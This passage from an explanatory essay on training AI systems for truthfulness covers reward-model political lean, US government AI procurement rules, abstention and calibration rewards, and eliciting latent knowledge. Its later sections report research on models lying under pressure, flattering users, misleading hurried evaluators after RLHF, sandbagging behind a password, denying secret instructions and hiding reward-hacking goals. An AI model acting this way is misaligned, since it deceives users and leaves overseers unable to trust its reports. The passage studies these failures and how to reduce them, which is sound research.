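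3. They had each reward model score 13,855 pairs of political statements on the same topic, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Another language model, GPT-3.5, had written the pairs, with instructions to keep the two sides similar in style and length.

The researchers repeated the training five times for each of the 12 combinations of model and collection. In 11 of the 12, the left-leaning statements got a higher average score, and the gap usually grew with model size. Three publicly available reward models, trained on people's general preferences instead of facts, also favoured the left-leaning statements.

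Fulay and colleagues searched the training data for political content, using keywords and a language model, and removed what they found before training, so that content doesn't explain the result. They found some in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other collections. Only a few of these examples leaned left or right, such as a science question whose answer attributed recent global warming to human actions.

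Style is another possible cause. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained "not" more often, for example, a reward model might learn to give lower scores to statements with that word. To test this, the researchers trained a much simpler model that uses only runs of up to three words. When trained on the statements written by language models, it showed a similar political lean, so style may explain the lean in that case. On the other three collections, its results had no clear relation to those of the Pythia models.

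This test can miss differences in tone, which a larger model can detect. In one sample pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs and lead to a more sustainable future. The right-leaning one is that clean energy subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. A reward model that had learned to prefer hopeful sentences would favour the left-leaning statement regardless of the facts about energy.

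A reward model that tracked truth would be right to favour the left-leaning statements if they contained more true claims. Fulay and colleagues didn't test whether they did, but their analysis by topic suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. For the models trained on facts, the left-leaning statements led by an estimated 0.23 points of reward on labour unions but only 0.07 on climate change, where scientific evidence bears much more directly on the dispute. On the death penalty, the right-leaning statements led by 0.15. Many of the statements, such as that abortion should be illegal, make no factual claim, so accuracy can't explain a preference for or against them.

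Another explanation, suggested by Fulay and colleagues, is that a model may have learned during pretraining how some issues divide people politically. If factually reliable sources lean left more often, a reward model trained to favour true statements might come to favour whatever those sources tend to say. This explanation resembles the persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues. It would not require any political content in the later training.

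Researchers could test whether accuracy plays a part by having fact-checkers from both political sides label the factual claims in each pair. If the reward models still favoured the left-leaning statements in pairs where both statements' claims were true, accuracy would not be the reason. The study also covers only fairly small reward models, so it doesn't show how far chatbots trained with them would lean.

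### The US government's truth-seeking requirement

The result matters to companies that sell language models to the US government, which now asks for both truthfulness and political neutrality. President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs agencies to buy only models developed under these two principles.

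- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully. It must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

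Despite its name, the first principle requires truthfulness and a rough form of calibration. It doesn't require a model to look for evidence or revise its beliefs.

Trump supported the order with three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its images, and historical records show that these images are wrong. Another made images celebrating the achievements of other races but refused to do so for white people, which is unequal treatment but not a false statement. A third model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Most people would probably reject that view, but it is a moral judgement that records and measurements can't disprove.

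The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, then had to tell agencies how to apply the principles. Director Russell Vought's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), set no test of truth and no minimum score. Agencies must ask a seller for its rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training and evaluation, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They can also ask for more, including the model's standing instructions, the steps its developer took to make its answers factual, and the results of bias tests. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

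One example of a bias test in Vought's memo is to compare a model's responses to pairs of prompts on political topics, much as Fulay and colleagues did. A chatbot with the same lean as their reward models would probably do badly on such a test, whatever the cause. If it leaned that way because one side's statements were more accurate, the seller could satisfy the neutrality principle only by making the model less truthful.

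The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to follow it there too. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own guidance in May.

The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, has since weakened the requirement. It published drafts of a contract clause in March and June 2026 and the final version on September 28, effective October 19, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments". Instead, sellers must make "reasonable efforts"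 to have their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. They must also report, within seven days, any change that makes a model materially less truthful. The government can still test models for truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend a model at any time.

The Pentagon has kept the original principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that it told its purchasing officials in a memo of October 20, 2026 that compliance was mandatory, though they could adapt the contract wording to each purchase. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* says sellers have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that appears to violate the principles.

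In July 2026 another agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), proposed a rule that would apply beyond government purchases. Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC, which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, would treat a company as deceptive if it secretly steers its model's answers towards an ideological aim. Errors that come from the technology's limits would not count by themselves, and a company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently enough. In principle, the FTC could therefore apply the rule by comparing what a company did with what it told its customers, without ruling on which answers are true.

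The order that led to the proposal makes a larger assumption. According to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), the order told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Applying that explanation requires someone to decide which outputs were truthful before the change.

### Who gets to define truth

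There are good reasons to have some standard. Evans and colleagues point out that one AI system could tell personalised lies to millions of people, and that people who can't tell its true statements from its false ones can protect themselves only by disbelieving both. Developers also decide what to reward as true, and most customers have no say. A public rule at least gives outsiders something to criticise. The General Services Administration, for example, changed its clause after two rounds of comments.

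The main objection is that whoever enforces the standard also decides what it means. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. She worries that officials could label some content ideological and refuse to work with a company because of it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks an official could still use the final clause to pressure a seller, though less easily than under the earlier drafts. McSherry's colleagues Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object more broadly to the FTC's plan in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, saying that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

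Evans and colleagues warned of this danger in 2021, although they favour truthfulness standards. They write that every procedure for judging truth makes errors, and that political interests could take control of one and use it for propaganda or censorship. Even a well-meaning body could make current opinion harder to correct. They therefore recommend rules that target only egregious falsehoods, leave AI systems free to propose unconventional theories, and don't tie later rulings too closely to earlier ones.

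The objection is weaker when outsiders can check the enforcer's decision. If an official rejected a model for stating that Vikings came from Scandinavia, anyone could use historical evidence to show that the official was wrong. A seller whose model failed a test for "unsolicited ideological content" would have no similar evidence, because the test depends on what the official considers ideological. The truth-seeking principle is therefore easier to defend than the neutrality principle, at least for questions of fact.

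### Checkable standards and delegated judgement

Checkable standards exist for arithmetic, formal proof, the behaviour of a program on given inputs, physical measurement, and forecasts with a clear deadline. Two people who distrust each other can apply the same check and should get the same result. Someone still has to choose the test cases or word the question, but others can find the mistakes, as they would when the leap-year program gave the wrong answer for 2100.

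Only some claims in medicine, history and economics can be checked against a clear standard. A clinical trial or a dated letter is evidence, but somebody has to judge whether the trial was well run or the letter is genuine. Developers mostly have to leave that judgement to experts, though they can test the experts to some extent. For example, they could ask a panel to predict which of 100 published findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the studies, then wait for the results. If the panel is right about 80 of them, the developers can estimate its reliability on that kind of question and weight its labels accordingly.

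In ethics, much of politics and decisions about what is "ideological", developers can only delegate judgement to a panel, because no later result will show which panel was right. They may still have good reasons to train on the panel's labels, since a chatbot has to respond somehow when a user asks whether the death penalty is wrong. But the training program rewards agreement with the panel exactly as it rewards a correct sum, so the model can't use the score to distinguish answers that have been checked from answers that only match the panel's judgement.

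## Does rewarding correct answers make a model truthful?

Rewarding correct answers can teach a model to state falsehoods, even when every label is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this happens because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday, for example, has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point instead of none. Guessing never lowers a model's score, so training for such scores favours guessing.

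The paper's first example is the birthday of Adam Kalai, its lead author. The researchers told DeepSeek-V3 to give the date only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Of the ten popular benchmarks they also examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it below an answer with made-up details. Developers compete on these benchmarks, so the paper argues that adding a separate hallucination test won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

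### Making wrong answers cost something

The proposed alternative sets a confidence threshold *t* and states it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's answer has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 80%, its expected score is 0.2 points, so it should answer. A threshold of zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading, where the model that is 60% sure has an expected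 score of 0.6 points and should guess.

The rule can't prevent errors that a model is confident about. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that some wrong answers are familiar misconceptions rather than guesses. If a model is 95% sure that a broken mirror brings bad luck, the rule requires it to say so at any threshold below 95%.

The scoring is also crude, a limitation noted in the paper. A date that is wrong by one day gets the same penalty as an invented medical treatment, and a biography with one error in fifty claims counts as wrong. The scoring rule doesn't account for some ways people express doubt, such as leaving out a detail or asking what the question means.

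In September 2025, the mathematician Wei Xing argued in The Conversation that users would abandon ChatGPT if it replied "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. Stating the threshold partly answers this objection, because a user who wants a best guess can ask for one. But companies would still have an incentive to make confident answers the default.

A stated threshold may also have little effect on how often a model abstains. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined to answer 20% of the questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

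Moon then told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. A model that often declines to answer may therefore just be responding to the wording of its instructions.

### Training with three outcomes

Developers can also build the penalty into training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. They used GRPO, a common form of reward training that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above their average.

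Suppose every answer in a group is either wrong or "I don't know". Under a right-or-wrong reward, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from the group. Under a three-outcome reward, "I don't know" scores above the group's average, so the model becomes more likely to say it. In groups that also contained right answers, the researchers found that training made "I don't know" less common.

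The table gives results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, averaged over four sets of questions. The model had search results to work from in each case.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-way reward lowered accuracy by about 8 points and the rate of wrong answers by about 29 points. When the model trained with the three-way reward answered, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the other model. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer, the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward is better.

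The researchers trained on only one of the four sets, but wrong answers fell on the others too. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, wrong answers fell from 73.7% with the right-or-wrong reward to 15.9%, but right answers also fell from 26.1% to 15.0%. On school mathematics, the trained model got 84.6% right, compared with 83.0% for the original. A second model, Qwen 2.5, declined about 91% of the MuSiQue questions after training when it had no search results, and its right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%.

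This kind of reward sets one threshold for every use, although a doctor may want a higher one than someone writing a pub quiz. In an earlier attempt to train a single model for many thresholds, the model behaved the same way at all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this failure to a step in GRPO that divides each score by the spread of scores in its group.

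If half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong, the right and wrong answers score 1 and −1 at a threshold of 50%, and 1 and −9 at 90%. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which turns both pairs into +1 and −1, so the larger penalty is lost. The researchers removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on, so that they wouldn't dominate it.

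Across eight benchmarks, the resulting model, with 4 billion parameters, declined about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and about 49% at a threshold of 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% required at the highest threshold. The benchmarks included science questions, while the training questions covered only mathematics and general knowledge.

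### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with a confidence *c*, and rewarded it with

reward = correct − (*c* − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the earlier penalty for forecasts, known as the Brier score. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest reports do best on average. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.27.

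A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer and states zero confidence earns exactly 0, even though its stated confidence is perfectly accurate. An honest report on an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This wouldn't hold if a logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, replaced the squared term. With a 10% chance of being right, an honest report would then earn about −0.23 on average, and the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would still earn 0.

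This reward can be derived from the threshold rule. Suppose a model states confidence *c*, and a developer applies every threshold *t* between 0 and 1, counting the model as answering whenever *c* is above *t*. A right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, which leads to the same decisions as before. The average score over all thresholds is then half the reward used by Damani and colleagues. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves more generally that a model can't gain by misreporting its confidence when a reward combines thresholds in this way.

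The researchers trained Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, on questions that came with eight paragraphs of text, and sometimes removed the evidence needed for the answer from the text. Its accuracy on such questions was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. Its expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37. The method lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the model didn't have to decline any questions.

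The gain carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, where the calibration error was 0.21 with the new reward, 0.46 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.40 before any training. The right-or-wrong reward made calibration on unfamiliar questions worse, and the new reward roughly halved the original error. But an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large enough to mislead a user who takes the model's stated confidence literally.

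### Rewarding what a model seems to know

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, tried to account for what a model knows about each question. They sampled six answers per question from the model. They counted the model as having the knowledge if at least one answer was right, and as "honest" if all six had the same meaning. They then added a description of both results to the prompt and trained the model with one reward for correctness and another that depended on those results.

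"Honest" here means consistent. A model that repeats the same misconception six times would count as honest but lacking knowledge. That may fit the earlier definition of honesty, but consistency alone can't show whether the model believes what it says.

Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) trained with FAITH correctly answered 74.3% of the questions it was counted as knowing, compared with 61.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The share of all questions that it either answered correctly from knowledge or rightly declined rose from 38.2% to 45.7%. On a set of questions from outside the training data, the two measures rose less, from 66.5% to 68.0% and from 31.2% to 34.0%. The results don't include the share of questions declined, so it is unclear how many fewer questions the model answered.

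The reward may not be the main cause of the improvement. Fine-tuning with the descriptions alone had already reached 72.3% and 44.5%. As the formula is written, the second reward depends on the question, not the answer, so it adds the same amount to every answer to a given question and can't favour any of them. With Mistral, another model, reward training lowered the second measure on the outside questions from 41.8% to 38.7%. FAITH then recovered part of this loss by adding a step that looked up Wikipedia passages.

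Sampled answers are also weak evidence of what a model has learned. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, tested an earlier method that counts a question as unanswerable unless the model gets it right every time. They used Pythia, whose pretraining text is public, and found that 94.7% of the questions labelled unanswerable had an answer in that text. The model may not have stored all of those answers, but rewarding "I don't know" on such questions may teach a model to withhold facts it would give if prompted better.

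### How often models still guess

Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because they are percentages of different totals. In its announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, though it made almost three times as many errors.

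GPT-5-thinking-mini's hallucination rate on this test is 26% of all questions, but 54% of the questions it answered. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses a third definition for its AA-Omniscience benchmark. It takes the questions a model didn't get right and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. By that measure, GPT-5-thinking-mini's rate would be 33% and o4-mini's would be 99%. A model can lower the first rate by declining every question, so a hallucination rate means little without the share of questions answered.

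Tests from 2026 suggest that models still answer too often when errors are heavily penalized. Moon reports that a newer version of Kalai's study tested four frontier models with stated thresholds. Unlike most of the small open models, all four declined more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, each scored lower than a model that declines every question.

The small models also scored below that level at a threshold of 75%, partly because they didn't know many of the answers. When Moon told them never to decline, they got only 35% to 61% right. A low score therefore doesn't by itself show how bad a model is at deciding when to answer. To judge that, one has to check which questions the model answers and whether its choices change with the threshold.

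### Approval as the reward

All the rewards described so far need an answer key. Much of what people ask chatbots has none, so developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. Suppose raters prefer a flattering false answer to a blunt true one 60% of the time. The reward model will score the false answer higher, and a chatbot trained hard enough to maximize that score may give the false answer nearly every time.

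Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found signs of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in five chatbots. The chatbots often gave up right answers when a user questioned them, and they rated arguments more favourably when the user claimed to like them. In comparisons that people had made for training, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

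A chatbot can also learn to make its errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, the evaluators approved more answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by about 24% on questions about long passages and 18% on programming tasks. Critics have argued that flaws in the training setup made this failure more likely than it would be in practice, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

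*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure speech that is indifferent to truth, an idea it takes from Frankfurt. Its "bullshit index" is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between what a model appears to believe and what it claims. A model that always states its beliefs scores 0, and so does one that always states the opposite, because a consistent liar's claims also depend on its beliefs. A score near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. The index rose after RLHF, and models more often claimed that a product had a feature when they had no information about whether it did. One would expect this if people rated the answers before finding out whether the product worked.

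Approval training doesn't always make models less truthful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that RLHF and similar methods have reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which raters can often recognise. Wei and colleagues got mixed results from RLHF. When Llama 3.1 had search results, RLHF raised its average share of right answers from 37.7% to 42.9% and lowered its share of wrong ones from 54.1% to 49.6%. Without search results, right answers fell from 32.1% to 20.7% and wrong ones rose from 53.1% to 57.8%.

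Developers have tried to reduce sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model was too flattering, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. When training GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. The GPT-5 system card reports that the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. This method works to the extent that the scorer can distinguish flattery from deserved agreement.

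Liang and colleagues had proposed another remedy, in which evaluators rate advice only after seeing a simulation of what happens when a user follows it. An evaluator who sees that the recommended camera lacks the promised feature is less likely to reward the chatbot for promising it. The method relies on an accurate simulation, but it gives evaluators evidence that isn't affected by the chatbot's tone.

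### When agreeing with the grader means being right

Training rewards any answer the grader accepts, whether the grader is an answer key, a program or a person. The grader's mistakes therefore change what a model learns, even under the threshold rule. Suppose the threshold is 75% and the grader accepts every right answer but also half of the wrong ones. A model that is 60% sure of its answer has an 80% chance of being marked right (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), so it scores better on average by answering than by declining. The same is true whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the grader accepts more than three-quarters of wrong answers, the model scores best on average by never declining.

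Graders can also be too strict. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that a program looking for an exact match may reject a valid answer because the answer key doesn't list that form of a name. If such a program rejects 10% of right answers and all wrong ones, a model needs to be 83% sure before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. In a random sample of 240 replies, Moon found that a language model grader agreed with carefully checked labels 97.1% of the time, while a simple matching program agreed 83.8% of the time.

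A calibration reward has the same limitation. It trains a model to output the probability that its grader will mark the answer right. If the answer key contains a misconception, the highest-scoring model will give that misconception as its answer with full confidence. Better training would improve the model's score but also make it repeat the error more consistently.

Rewarding agreement with a grader rewards truth when the grader's verdict depends on the facts and the model can't influence it in any other way. A program that tests code on a wide range of hidden inputs comes close to this, as does an answer key that is drawn from good records and accepts different wordings. The reward must also favor declining to answer over making a poor guess. A hurried rater's verdict depends on the facts only when errors are easy to see, so training on approval can remove a well-known conspiracy theory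 from a model's answers and still reward a false claim about an unfamiliar product.

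## Can honesty be trained so that it holds where nobody can check?

Even if a grader makes no mistakes during training, its scores can't distinguish a model that says what it believes from one that predicts what the grader will accept. Both give the same answers wherever the grader is right, so both earn full marks. They differ only on questions the grader would get wrong, which are the ones where people most need an honest answer.

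*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system guards a diamond by operating complicated machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge from the predicted video whether the diamond looks safe, and the system searches for plans they would approve.

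Some plans would fool them. A thief might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predictor has to take this into account to get the video right, so its calculations must reflect the theft in some way. This is latent knowledge, or knowledge of things the people asking can't observe.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, then hope it stays honest about scenes people can't follow.

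### The direct translator and the human simulator

Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. A human simulator, as *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes it, fills in the hidden facts "as a human would by looking at the data". (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge.) If a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there because a person watching the video would think so.

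Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the translator, since the predictor already represents what is happening and the reporter only has to express it. But simulating a person's reasoning may take less computation than translating a powerful system's internal concepts, and training might then favour the simulator. They therefore apply a worst-case standard, under which a training method fails if anyone can describe a consistent situation where it would produce a dishonest reporter.

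In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions to the problem it had published. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because an honest reporter distinguishes between situations that look the same on camera. However, a human simulator could earn this reward by choosing at random among the answers a person would consider possible.

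Developers could also penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's internal state hardly changes. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched room. The thief makes ten attempts, each twice as fast as the last, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera never records it moving. An honest reporter would answer almost identically about the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator would report a theft on the ninth and a safe diamond on the tenth. But the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a small internal change that stands for a large change in the world. An honest reporter's answers would then change just as abruptly.

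The prizes went to proposals that overcame the counterexamples already on the list, but the organisers then found new counterexamples to those proposals. None of the proposals is therefore guaranteed to work, though any of them might still work on a real system.

### The weather reporter and the theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that a large class of training methods can't offer such a guarantee. Its main example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather. The system and its developers receive the same report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but no instrument records it. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the report, but to judge an answer about sunshine they have to infer whether the sun was shining.

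The theorem uses the following definitions:

- An answer is honest if it is the one that the model considers most probable, given what it observes.
- An evaluator gives a reward of 1 to an answer that matches its own best guess, and 0 to any other.
- An evaluation simulator is a model that always gives the answer it expects the evaluator to consider right. It is a human simulator whose evaluator need not be human.
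- A model is robustly capable in a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in all of them.
- A training method is indifferent if, for all the developers know, it might produce any model that is robustly capable in the training situations.

Rewarding true answers encourages honesty if the evaluator judges every answer correctly. The paper compares this to rewarding a football referee for each call that an infallible video system confirms after the match. The referee does best by always calling what he thinks most likely, which is honest even when he is wrong. The paper also proves that, for a sufficiently capable model with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the true ones.

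Predictable mistakes by the evaluator reverse this incentive. Suppose the developers count every warm, dry day as sunny, but those with a strong wind are usually overcast. A model that has learned this pattern still scores higher by answering "sunny" on those windy days. The paper's first result is that every robustly capable model is dishonest in such a case. Random mistakes, such as typing errors in the labels, don't necessarily have this effect, because a model can't predict when to copy them.

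The second result, the impossibility theorem, covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. The proof has four steps:

1. Compare two reward rules. The first pays for the answer that is most probable given the model's information, and the second pays for agreeing with the evaluator.
2. In the training situations the evaluator is always right, so the same answers earn the most under both rules.
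3. In some other situation the evaluator is wrong. For example, the rain gauge might jam at zero, and the model might learn of the fault when the developers don't. The developers would conclude from the dry report that it was sunny. The first rule then pays for "overcast" and the second for "sunny".
4. Take a model that follows the second rule everywhere. By step 2 it earns full reward in training, so an indifferent method may produce it, although it will be dishonest when the gauge jams.

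The proof depends mainly on the second step. More training examples don't help if the evaluator is right about all of them, because the honest model and the simulator earn the same reward on each one. A developer could add examples with jammed gauges, but only after learning that gauges can jam, and the theorem would still apply to faults nobody had thought of.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that an indifferent method *may* produce a simulator, but not how likely that is. A method that produced an honest model 999 times out of 1,000 would be consistent with the theorem.

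Real training may favor either honest reporting or imitating the evaluator, because it tends to find some solutions more easily than others. If honest reporting is easier to find, most trained models might be honest, but developers would be relying on a tendency of the training process that the rewards don't enforce. If imitating the evaluator is easier, the same tendency makes honest models less likely.

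The theorem also assumes that developers reward only what a model does, so it doesn't show that methods which read a model's internal activations must fail. For instance, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reports that linear probes usually recovered the right answer from models that gave wrong ones whenever the name "Bob" was in the prompt. Such methods may still fail for other reasons, since a truth probe may detect what a reliable speaker would say. The theorem does apply to systems that only answer questions and have no aims of their own, such as the proposed Scientist AI, so building one doesn't help.

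The theorem makes the problem look easier than it is by assuming that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so that every question has a clear counterpart in the model's own terms. An advanced system might use concepts that people lack, and it would then be unclear what counted as an honest answer to a human question.

Because the theorem can't say how often training goes wrong, researchers have to find out by testing models.

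### Lying about facts that a model knows

The MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues tests whether models lie under pressure about facts they know, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. Some prompts give the model a role with a reason to mislead. Some give it a private fact and a false story for the user. Others ask it to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft containing false statements, or write disinformation.

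Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among those whose full results they show, none was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. In the other cases, the models lied, evaded the question, or had no consistent belief to compare their answers with. No single kind of pressure accounted for most of the lies. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models tended to admit they had lied, which suggests that the false statements were not simply mistakes.

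The researchers took care not to give the models evidence for the falsehoods, because a prompt that begins "new research suggests" might change what a model believes, and its answer would then be wrong but honest. They also checked 150 examples by hand. The automated scoring matched their judgments 86.4% of the time, so a difference of a few points between two models may be noise.

Ren and colleagues found that models with more training compute were no more honest, so they attribute the differences in honesty mainly to developers' design choices and fine-tuning. If they are right, better fine-tuning might make models more honest, though improvement on questions developers can check doesn't guarantee improvement on questions they can't.

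### Honesty training on unrelated examples

Researchers can imitate a situation where nobody can check a model's honesty by acting as if they can't check it themselves. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to make dishonest Claude models honest in five test situations. They used no correct answers or examples from those situations, and any training data had to be unrelated to them.

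| Situation | What the model misstates or hides | Why it does so |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | A fact that it states correctly without pressure | Its instructions give it a role with a reason to lie |
| Harmful request | The right answer to a multiple-choice question | The user implies a harmful purpose |
| Password | Its ability to solve mathematics problems | The researchers trained it to do badly without the password |
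| Secret instruction | A coded instruction that it is following | The researchers trained it to deny having one |
| Hidden goal | Its habit of exploiting flaws in reward models | The researchers trained it to conceal the habit |

For training, they generated about 10,000 sets of instructions that encourage deception. In one, a car technician has to play down dangerous faults. In some examples, the user asks whether the model has deceptive goals, and the model answers that its instructions tell it to minimise safety problems. In others, the model has already told a driver that grinding brakes are normal, and admits this was dishonest when the driver asks again. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the honest replies.

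The average rate of honest answers across the five situations rose from 27% to 52%. It reached 65% when the researchers also used a prompt that put the model in an "honest-only" mode. Fine-tuning on code, ordinary instructions or web text had clearly smaller effects, so the improvement wasn't only due to the models losing the ability to lie. None of the training data contained the right answers to the tests, so the models must already have had that knowledge.

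This is the best evidence in this section that honesty can carry over to new situations, though the results were uneven. With the best combination of training and prompt, honesty was near or above 80% for MASK, harmful requests and secret instructions. The password-locked model recovered only 58% of its unlocked performance. The hidden goal was harder still, with fine-tuning alone reaching 36%, compared with 10% for prompting. Part of the success on MASK may come from its resemblance to the training examples, which also included instructions to deceive.

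It isn't always clear that these models were lying. A model trained to fail without a password might believe its wrong solutions. To test this, the researchers had the model write the user's next message. The imagined user pointed out an error after 77% of wrong solutions, but also after 40% of right ones. For the model with the hidden goal, the researchers couldn't be sure how much it knew about that goal, so nobody knows what a perfect score would be.

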